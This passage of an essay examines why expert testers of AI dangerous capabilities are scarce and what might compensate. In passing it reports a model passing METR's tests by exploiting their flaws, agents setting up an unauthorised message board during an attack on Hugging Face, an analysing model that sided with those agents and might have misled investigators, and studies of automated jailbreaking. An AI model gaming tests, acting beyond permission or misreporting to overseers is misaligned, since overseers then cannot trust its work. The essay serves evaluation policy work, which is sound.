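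Even a correct score needs interpreting. A model that correctly answers 60% of questions about growing viruses might be fairly harmless if it fails on an essential step, or dangerous if a good textbook covers the 40% it gets wrong.

An expert in the wrong field may test a model little better than an engineer would. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported after a workshop on AI testing that a red team's expertise may not match the goals of the exercise. Someone who is very good at jailbreaking can extract a recipe from a model without being able to tell whether it works.

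### How the fields differ

In cybersecurity, a computer can do much of the grading. A tester can hide a secret string of text on a protected machine, and a model that returns the string has broken in. Once an expert has built the target, the evaluator can run thousands of attempts without the expert reviewing each one.

Cybersecurity also has a larger supply of people. ISC2, a professional body, estimated in 2024 that about 5.5 million people worked in the field worldwide, although only a small share attack networks for a living. CSET describes red teaming as fairly mature in cybersecurity, whereas workshop participants said that AI red teaming has no agreed best practices.

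Cyber tests still need some experts. AISI took five months to build its Zero Energy network, and somebody had to notice that GPT-5.6 Sol was passing METR's tests by exploiting flaws in them. But a shortage of expert judges is less likely to delay a cyber test than a biology test.

A computer can't check a laboratory plan by looking for a secret string. The surest way to find out whether the plan works is to follow it, which can take weeks and, with a dangerous virus, may be illegal. Evaluators therefore ask experts to judge plans on paper, or to write multiple-choice questions that a computer can mark. Expertise is also narrow. When SecureBio compared models with biologists on some of its tests, it gave the biologists questions that matched their specialities.

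Chemistry often gets less attention than biology. The US government's 2024 consultation covered both chemical and biological AI models, but the Johns Hopkins centre limited its recommendations to biology. A chemical weapon doesn't reproduce, so an attacker has to make every gram of it. Good testers therefore check whether a model can help someone fix a failed reaction or produce more of a substance, as well as whether it can name toxic compounds. Few people have done such work legally with nerve agents, because the Chemical Weapons Convention lets each country hold at most one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, for purposes such as testing protective equipment.

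Secrecy is the main obstacle in nuclear security. US law treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, so a weapons scientist may commit a crime by telling an evaluator that a model's answer is correct. Anthropic dealt with this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which tested the company's models itself and gave the company a list of warning signs that the agency was free to share. An attacker would also need uranium or plutonium, so an expert has to judge how much a correct answer would help.

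Mental health has many more experts and almost no secret information, but the experts disagree. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes OpenAI's work with more than 170 clinicians, who agreed with one another on 71–77% of the model responses they assessed. Harm can also build up over weeks of conversation, so a clinician who sees a single reply may miss it. Hiring more psychologists would help with the volume of work but wouldn't settle what a good answer is.

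A general-purpose model needs tests in all of these fields and others. Jefferson Public Radio reports that evaluation guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology also call for experts in privacy, bias and physical safety.

### Why so few people qualify

Nobody has counted this workforce, so any claim about the size of the shortage is partly guesswork. Brundage and colleagues describe the pool of technical experts as small, and they want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for regular measurements of auditing capacity and its growth rate.

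Expert testers are scarce because some of the fields they come from are small and take a long time to enter. A biology doctorate in the United States usually takes five years or more, and only some graduates then work with dangerous pathogens.

Developers can also outbid evaluators for existing experts. In 2026, OpenAI advertised for a researcher on biological and chemical risks at up to £335,000 ($455,000), according to The Jerusalem Post, which cites BBC News. Anthropic offered $245,000–285,000 a year for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. It required at least five years' experience in defence against such weapons, and knowledge of dirty bombs.

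OpenAI's top figure would use almost half the budget of a $1 million AAL-2 audit. A chemist who joins a developer may well make its products safer, since the developer's own staff do most of the testing. But that chemist can no longer act as an independent check on the developer.

Independence rules reduce the number of available testers further. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies that outsiders would audit, and that excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. They would ban lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let others take part if they disclose their holdings. A former employee who is still in a cooling-off period could do narrow technical work on someone else's audit. Experts can't always sell their shares quickly, because many developers are private companies whose shares don't trade on a stock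 exchange.

These rules probably exclude more machine-learning specialists than virologists at present. That could change as developers hire virologists and pay them partly in shares.

A rule can also disqualify a whole organisation. In other industries, regulators often start to worry about an auditor's independence when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An evaluator with equal-sized clients would need at least seven to stay under 15%, and a specialist in frontier biology tests may not find that many. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

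Information about evaluations can also be dangerous to share. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American nonprofit, warned in *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) that detailed evaluation results could show attackers how to get round a model's safeguards. It recommended restricting access to test questions and methods as well as results. This is sensible, but it means that evaluators can't publish a difficult question for virologists everywhere to check for mistakes, and younger researchers can't learn by reading the best tests.

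Some qualified evaluators may also refuse the work. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor usually has much less money than a developer, so it may turn down the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit it couldn't afford to lose.

### Eighteen people for thirty places

An invented example shows how these limits combine. Suppose 500 specialists in the world know enough about a particular biological risk to test a model for it. If 60% of them have no conflict of interest, 300 remain. If 30% of those 300 have the necessary security clearance, 90 remain. If 20% of those 90 are free during the weeks before a release, the evaluator can choose from 18 people.

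Eighteen testers would be enough for one test that needs ten people. But if three developers release models at the same time and each test needs its own ten, the evaluators need 30.

The specialists have enough hours in total. If each of the 90 eligible people could give two weeks a year, they could provide 180 person-weeks of work, and the three two-week tests need only 60 person-weeks between them. If the releases came in different months, with 18 people free each time, every test would have enough staff. The shortage arises because too few eligible people are free when a test has to be run, and developers choose that timing. Even an evaluator with a long list of willing virologists would have struggled with the four working days SecureBio had with Astra.

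The calculation is probably too optimistic because it treats the three limits as unrelated. Someone with a clearance is more likely to work for a government laboratory and may need its permission to take other work. The specialists who know most about AI are also more likely to have worked for a developer. Some of the 18 might also be experts on a virus the test doesn't cover.

The estimate also wrongly assumes that every test requires a security clearance. SecureBio can ask an uncleared virologist about ordinary laboratory methods. Without the clearance requirement, 60 people would be available, twice as many as the three tests need. The shortage is therefore most severe for the tests closest to real weapons.

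### Why good questions wear out

The Virology Capabilities Test shows that models can outscore experts on an expert-written test as soon as it is introduced. Its questions cover practical laboratory work, such as why an experiment has failed, and leave out explicitly hazardous material. When Jasper Götting and colleagues introduced it in 2025, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities, while the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%.

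By late 2026, models that anyone could download were doing better than that. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for the company's own model, Beam, and 12 other open models on the 107 text-only questions of a revised version. Experts had scored 21.1% on these questions. Beam scored 52%, and the leading model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. The two versions contain different questions, so the scores can be compared only approximately with those from 2025, but the models' lead over the experts is large in both.

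The expert score of 21.1% understates how much the experts knew, because the marking gives no partial credit. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a person must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones to score. An expert who judged each of six statements correctly 77% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get the whole question right about 21% of the time. At 90% per statement, the score would be about 53%. On that assumption, the experts knew most of the material, and the models made fewer than half as many mistakes.

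AI models also outscore the typical expert on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which is more directly related to the danger. It covers laboratory work with viruses that biosecurity experts chose because someone might use them as weapons. SecureBio reports that a score of 31% is better than the typical expert's. All 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison scored higher, from 48.3% to 61%.

These scores leave room for improvement, so the tests can still rank models to some extent. But evaluators can no longer use them to show that a model knows less than a specialist. To do that, they need questions that fewer people can answer, and therefore fewer can write.

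World-Class Biology, a newer test, has 96 questions that ask for written answers about research problems and require what Reflection AI calls "rare expert knowledge". Biologists with doctorates averaged less than 14%. Kimi K3, the best of the 13 models tested, scored 47.9% on a version of the test that was only nine months old.

Someone must then decide whether such scores matter. Beam came first on the human pathogen test, but Reflection AI still gave it the lowest level of concern for biological weapons, partly because comparable open models were already available. That is a reasonable way to estimate how much one release adds to the danger, but if every developer uses it, a whole generation of models can improve without anyone judging whether the new level of capability is safe. An outside expert could make that judgement, but it can't be made automatically from a score.

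### Who checks the answers?

Harder questions also contain more unnoticed mistakes. Epoch AI, a research institute, had professional mathematicians write FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), it reported correcting errors in 42% of all the problems. Mathematicians can prove that an answer is right, but a virologist may need a laboratory to settle an argument about a failed experiment, so biology tests could contain many undiscovered errors.

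Such errors matter more as models improve. If 10% of the official answers are wrong, a model that gives only correct answers scores 90%. The errors hardly affect a comparison between models that score 20% and 40%, but they make a difference between 88% and 90% meaningless. The better model might score lower because some of its correct answers are marked wrong.

Software has the same problem, even though it has many more experts. When METR (2026) updated the tasks it uses to measure how long models can work alone, it removed 15 of the original 170 and changed the definitions of 40 more, about a third of the set in total. It generally made these changes because a description was confusing, a model could easily cheat, or the scoring contained errors.

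Written answers are even harder to check, because a grader has to recognise a good answer that isn't in the marking scheme. The grader doesn't always need to be as capable as the model to do this, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and a grader can look things up. But a biologist who would get 14% on World-Class Biology may not be a reliable judge when a model's answer disagrees with the official one.

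Reflection AI used experts' marking schemes and had three AI models vote on each answer. This saves a great deal of expert time, but all three models were also being tested, so each helped to mark its own answers. An evaluator could reduce this problem by using other models as judges. It would still need experts to check a sample of the marks, and those experts would have to be as good as the people who wrote the questions.

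### Longer tasks need more human time

METR's "time horizon" measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. METR gets these times by paying skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. This works well for a task that takes 20 minutes but becomes expensive for one that takes a week.

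In its January 2026 update, METR increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of the 31, one fewer than before, and estimated the rest. It also acknowledged that the set still had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do.

The quality of the human times can greatly change the result. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses an unusual method to estimate the same kind of time horizon. If properly motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks as the people METR hired, the method's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes, compared with the 444 billion in the title. METR's own method varies much less, but its estimate of 320 minutes for the same model still had a range of 170 to 729.

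If METR wanted three people to complete each of the 26 tasks it hadn't timed, at eight hours per attempt, it would need at least 624 hours of work, which it could easily pay for. But the tasks have to get longer as the models improve. METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate it grows about sevenfold in a year, so the same exercise would need more than 4,000 hours the following year and about 30,000 the year after. Professionals are also harder to recruit for weeks of work on one artificial task than for an afternoon.

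### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Evaluating models is harder in biology, because a written test can't show whether a person could carry out the laboratory work. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) warned in 2024 that evaluations of chemical and biological models did not yet reliably predict what would happen in a laboratory. Uplift studies address this by comparing people who have access to a model with people who don't.

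The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public study of this kind in a biology laboratory. They randomly gave 77 of 153 people with little laboratory experience access to leading AI models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training but no scientific instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

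Four of the people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the others (6.6%). The trial was too small for this to be reassuring, since the results are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. People with models also got further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues concluded that the models gave a modest benefit but did not substantially increase completion.

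Evaluators can't rely on written tests, because models that outperformed experts on biology questions did little to help beginners finish the work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

But such evidence is expensive. If everyone had attended every session, the participants would have spent nearly 24,000 hours in the laboratory. At $28 an hour, the lower rate in the computer-based study, their pay would come to about $670,000, not counting the cost of the laboratory, its staff and the experts who designed and marked the tasks. A larger trial would cost much more, and by a standard statistical calculation, researchers would need about 630 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of a 6.6% completion rate.

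The trial was also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session, and by then developers had released better models. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was about three times its estimate for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's leading model when the trial began. METR measures software work, so this doesn't show that the newer model would have helped more in a laboratory, but nobody could safely assume that the February result still applied.

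Some old results remain useful after a new release. If a model from 2025 already gave beginners a lot of help, a better one probably gives at least as much. Reassuring results go out of date much faster, and those are the ones a developer needs before a release. They can go out of date even without a new model, because a developer might change the safeguards or let the same model use more tools.

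More complicated products also make each test result less certain. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, told NPR that testing a whole system, or several AI agents together, introduces more sources of variation than testing a single model. Evaluators then need more test runs to get a clear answer, and more expert time to work out why the results differ.

### Would higher pay and steady demand be enough?

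The market could well solve much of this shortage, because skilled people move for interesting work and a reliable income. Vals AI nearly quadrupled its staff in 2026, and Andrew Freedman of Fathom expects an "influx of capital", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

Universities also have many more suitable people than the evaluators employ. Brundage and colleagues describe academia as a large pool of talent, including graduate students and postdoctoral researchers who have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income. They propose training these researchers as auditors, with special credentials in areas such as biosecurity.

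Hiring ten specialists for two weeks at the $455,000 annual salary OpenAI advertised would cost about $175,000. That is less than the lower estimate for the most limited kind of audit, and a tiny expense for a large developer.

In the invented example, higher pay would help mainly by making busy people available. The table shows how much each figure alone would have to change for the evaluators to find 30 people instead of 18.

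| What changes | Starting figure | Figure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are free in the release window | 20% | 33% |
| Share who have a clearance | 30% | 50% |
| Share with no conflict of interest | 60% | 100% |
| Number of specialists | 500 | 834 |

Raising the share of eligible people who are free from one in five to one in three looks achievable. An evaluator could pay specialists to keep certain weeks open, or pay a university to release them from teaching. Steady demand matters as well as high pay, because a virologist is more likely to keep time free for an evaluator that calls every spring than for one that calls without warning.

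The other figures are much harder to change quickly. In the United States, a government agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor a person's application for a security clearance, and the investigation often takes months. Higher pay may encourage more students to become virologists, but several more generations of models would come out before the first of them finished training. Someone who started work in chemical weapons defence today wouldn't have the five years' experience in Anthropic's advertisement until the end of 2031.

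Higher pay could even reduce the share of specialists without conflicts of interest if most of it comes from developers, because every specialist they hire stops being independent. Evaluators could raise their pay too, but in the short run they and the developers would be competing for the same 500 people. Some of the people they hired would leave vaccine research or public health laboratories, which also protect people from pandemics.

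The optimistic view is therefore most convincing for cybersecurity and mental health, where many people are already qualified and few tests depend on official secrets. Ordinary laboratory biology could probably follow within a year or two if universities took part. I expect money to produce more testers much more slowly for nerve agents, the most dangerous pathogens and nuclear weapons, because governments control who may learn about them and with whom those people may share what they know.

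Extra money also can't shorten every experiment. A richer evaluator could recruit 630 people instead of 153 and test them in several laboratories at once, but it would still have to wait for the participants to learn the techniques and for the cells to grow. A developer that planned to release its model the following month wouldn't have the result in time.

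## What can make up for the shortage of experts?

Higher pay will bring in new specialists only slowly, so evaluators also need to get more testing done with the ones they have. Software or less experienced people can do some of the marking, and if evaluators share their tests, experts need to write each one only once. Governments and developers can also make it possible for qualified people to take part who now stay away because they lack a security clearance or fear a lawsuit.

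### Automated attacks and marking

A model can write thousands of attempts to get round another model's safeguards, send them and sort the replies. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), Rob Mulla, Ads Dawson and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to solve 30 puzzles, most of which involved tricking a model. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. But only about 5% of the players used automation, and they may already have been the most skilled. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which sells automated testing.

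People still do better than automated attacks against some defences. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Their automated attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, but the roughly 500 people who entered a prize competition were even more successful.

Both studies measured skill at tricking models, not at judging whether the answers would work.

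Automated marking can still save experts a lot of time. Suppose a program makes 10,000 attempts to get help with a dangerous virus, and 100 of the replies would help. An automated marker that is right 95% of the time flags 95 of those 100 replies and 495 harmless ones. An expert then has to read 590 replies instead of 10,000. But a developer that published the number of flagged replies without this check would exaggerate the problem almost sixfold, and the five helpful replies the marker missed might be the most dangerous.

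Experts still have to mark a sample by hand to establish that 95% figure, and they have to repeat the check for each new model because more convincing wrong answers could lower the figure. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on this problem, which included work on calibrating automated red teaming against human expertise.

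Automated marking works best when experts have already written what a good answer contains. For HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical advice, 262 doctors helped write 48,562 marking criteria for 5,000 conversations. A model applied the criteria and agreed with doctors about as often as the doctors agreed with one another. A virology test could use the same method, but virologists would first have to spend a lot of time writing the criteria.

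Automation also needs a lot of computing power. AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate a model's cyber abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

### METR's use of AI to investigate the Hugging Face attack

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, used AI heavily to investigate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' activity and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The investigators used about $400,000 of free credits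 from OpenAI to search and summarise this material with the company's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. If the average was one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read each transcript and 65,000 hours to read them all. At $100 an hour, that would cost $6.5 million. Three people working eight hours a day for six days work 144 hours in total. Wijk and colleagues think a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in that time.

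But the investigators had to take much of the AI's work on trust. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often hard to understand, and made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Semafor describes one AI analyst playing down another's concern because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was the agents' own message board. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, called the work a "slop-vestigation".

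The AI may also have deliberately misled the investigators. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that analysed the evidence. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

Checking a random sample by hand would catch common mistakes, but it could easily miss a few deliberate misreports. Suppose ten of the 1,300 transcripts contained the most important evidence and the AI misreported all ten. A random sample of 100 transcripts would have about a 45% chance of including none of them, and reading the sample would take 5,000 hours.

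A cheaper check would be to use a second model from another developer, which would be less likely to make the same mistakes as the first. OpenAI might not want a rival's model to read its confidential records, but investigators could run an open model on OpenAI's own computers.

TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI was the subject of the investigation and also supplied the AI tool and the credits. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told the press that the field was using "unproven and currently flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate human time". His criticism is fair, but without the tools the investigators could have read only a few of the transcripts. More time would have helped them check the AI's work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR,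 a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

A thief used $600,000 of METR's free credits over three weeks in March, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. METR didn't notice, partly because its ordinary tests use so much computing power. An evaluator that wanted to automate its work without help from developers would need a large computing budget and better security.

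### Sharing tests and reporting them fully

One group of experts can write a test for many evaluators to use. Suppose ten specialists spend two weeks writing a set of virology questions, which is 20 person-weeks of work. If evaluators use the set on 13 models, as Reflection AI did with its virology questions, that comes to about one and a half person-weeks per model.

Shared tests are also appearing in chemistry. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risk AI models pose in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

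Experts can also reuse somebody else's result, but only if they know how the test worked. For its report on o3, OpenAI changed a published biology test called ProtocolQA from multiple choice to written answers. This made the test harder and more realistic, but it also meant nobody could directly compare the scores with those from the original.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts and wrote a three-page template for developers to fill in. A developer that follows the standard explains:

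- what threat the test relates to, and what score would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability;
- how many questions there are, where the marking criteria came from, and how anyone checked them;
- who or what marked the answers, how often human markers agreed, and whether anyone compared an automated marker with people or other automated markers;
- which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards, and how the testers tried to get the best performance from it;
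- how much the scores varied, and how people did on a comparable test;
- what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed that conclusion, how long it had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

An expert with this information might spot a weak test in an afternoon instead of spending two weeks rerunning it. But McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard covers the quality of the report, not of the test. A developer could follow it perfectly and still report a very poor test.

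Publishing the questions themselves could help attackers. It could also spoil the test, because the questions may end up in a model's training data. If a model can answer 40% of the questions unaided and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them, it will score 52%, and evaluators will overestimate how dangerous it is. A developer could also train a model to refuse those particular questions, which would make it look safer than it is.

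Evaluators can publish a few examples and keep the rest secret, but then outsiders can't check the rest. When the details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. One expert with a clearance could then check a test for everyone who can't see it.

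### Government testers

A government institute can sponsor its employees' security clearances and show them classified information about threats. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine existing auditing systems to work out which AI tests governments should run themselves. The nine included aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, company accounts and the approval of radio devices.

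Government bodies generally did more of the work when an accident could cause great harm, the risks were uncertain, checks were expensive and the information was sensitive. They were also more involved in industries with only a few large companies. In the United States, for example, officials judge the evidence on nuclear cybersecurity themselves, but mostly leave radio devices to private auditors.

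For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies, or experts they appoint, run tests for the most serious risks when those tests require sensitive information or deep access to a model. Private auditors could check how companies manage risk and security, and run standard sets of questions through an API, under government supervision. This would reserve most of the experts with security clearances for the tests that need them.

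The study describes who does the work in each industry but doesn't measure how well the work prevents accidents, so it shows that this division of work is common, not that it is best. Stein and colleagues also estimate that a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff, with up to a dozen people testing for a single threat, though they call their estimates rough.

Even a much smaller permanent team could help a lot. In the invented example, 90 specialists had a clearance and no conflict of interest, but only 18 of them, or a fifth, were free when evaluators needed 30. If a government institute employed 15 of the 90 full-time, all 15 would be available, and the same share of the remaining 75 would fill the other 15 places.

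Those 15 people would cost about $6.8 million a year at the highest salary OpenAI advertised for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. The US testing centre, CAISI, received only $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in the House would give it $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

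Britain has built a much larger institute. According to the annual report of DSIT, the government department that runs AISI, the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. AISI also has close links with the intelligence services. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to AISI.

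CAISI has also had trouble keeping its directors and its independence. The White House removed one director in April 2026 after four days, and SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that the next resigned in July. In between, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The government later renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. By November its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

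A government can act on test results that it keeps secret, but other evaluators can't learn from them, and the public can't tell whether politics influenced them. An institute that isn't free to publish also can't provide the public statements that McCaslin and colleagues recommend. Private evaluators therefore remain useful even where the government does its own tests.

### Protection for uninvited researchers

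Academics and independent researchers can test a released model without an invitation, but they risk losing their accounts because developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to get round safeguards. The artist Reid Southen lost access to the image generator Midjourney after he showed that it would reproduce scenes from films.

Researchers may also worry about the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research. But companies can still sue, and asking a chatbot how to make a toxin may not count as security research.

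In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for people who test AI models. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. A criminal could pretend to be a researcher, so a university or another independent body could approve researchers in advance. This would also make it harder for a developer to admit only researchers it likes.

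*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) added two proposals. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form, and a shared system would send each report to every developer that might be affected.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned these proposals into a working tool. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers didn't know which reporting options existed. With FLARE-AI, a researcher can fill in one form and send it to several developers, security organisations and databases. The tool also gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even for research.

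FLARE-AI reduces the paperwork but can't stop a developer from suing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offer some legal protection to people who follow their rules when reporting security flaws, but much of the testing that matters for safety falls outside those rules. For example, Longpre and colleagues found that Google's reward programme for AI flaws excludes harmful content, which people have to report elsewhere. All three companies and xAI have also accepted the EU code's ban on retaliating against evaluators.

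Legislators could extend this protection to more developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supported safe harbours for outside evaluators. SB 53, which California passed later that year, protected whistleblowers inside AI companies but didn't give outside researchers a safe harbour.

Uninvited researchers can usually test only the public product, so they are more likely to find a weak safeguard than a hidden ability. Developers also need people to read the reports researchers send, and making reporting easier can bring in many bad ones. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 after receiving too many worthless ones written with AI.

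### Training, secondments and part-time panels

Evaluators could also give some of the specialists' work to people with less experience. Suppose a test that now needs ten specialists instead used four to write the questions and settle disputed answers, and six trained postdoctoral researchers to do the routine marking. Three tests at once would then need 12 specialists instead of 30, so the 18 in the invented example would be enough. The specialists would first need time to train the researchers, so evaluators should start in a quiet period between releases.

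Secondments, in which people work temporarily for another organisation, can bring in experts who don't want to leave their jobs permanently. Kratsios wants CAISI to recruit people for "tours of duty". An American law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, already lets universities, some nonprofits and federally funded laboratories lend staff to government agencies for up to two years at first. A weapons chemist from a national laboratory may already have security clearance, so seconding one could be much quicker than training and clearing somebody new.

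Experts who can spare only a few weeks a year could join a standing panel. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with framework agreements that make it quicker to appoint them. If officials also checked for conflicts of interest in advance, an evaluator with only four days to test a model could spend them on testing instead of paperwork.

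The EU's scientific panel has had 60 independent experts since June 2026, TNW reports. But they cover every kind of AI risk, so only a few of them may know about a particular virus.

### How soon each remedy could help

Developers and evaluators can adopt the quickest remedies on their own. A developer could follow STREAM in its next report or change its terms of service within weeks. Evaluators already use AI to generate attacks and sort transcripts.

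| Remedy | Expert work it saves or adds | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks and sorting | Writing attempts and reading most of the replies | Already in use |
| Fuller reports and shared tests | Repeating other experts' work | Within a year |
| Safe harbours and shared flaw reports | Adds outside testers, mainly of public products | Within a year, if developers agree |
| Panels and secondments | Adds experts who have other jobs | Within a year for people who already have clearances |
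| Reliable automated marking in biology | Marking most written answers | Probably longer, because experts must check it first, sometimes in a laboratory |
| Large government institutes | Adds permanent staff who can see secret information | Several years in the United States, if Congress pays for them |
| Training new specialists | Adds people in every field | A year or two for routine marking, much longer for dangerous pathogens and weapons |

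For nerve agents and nuclear weapons, secondments from government laboratories look like the best way to get more testers within a year. The laboratories would have to give up some of their own experts, so governments would need to decide that testing AI models was worth delaying other work on weapons defence.
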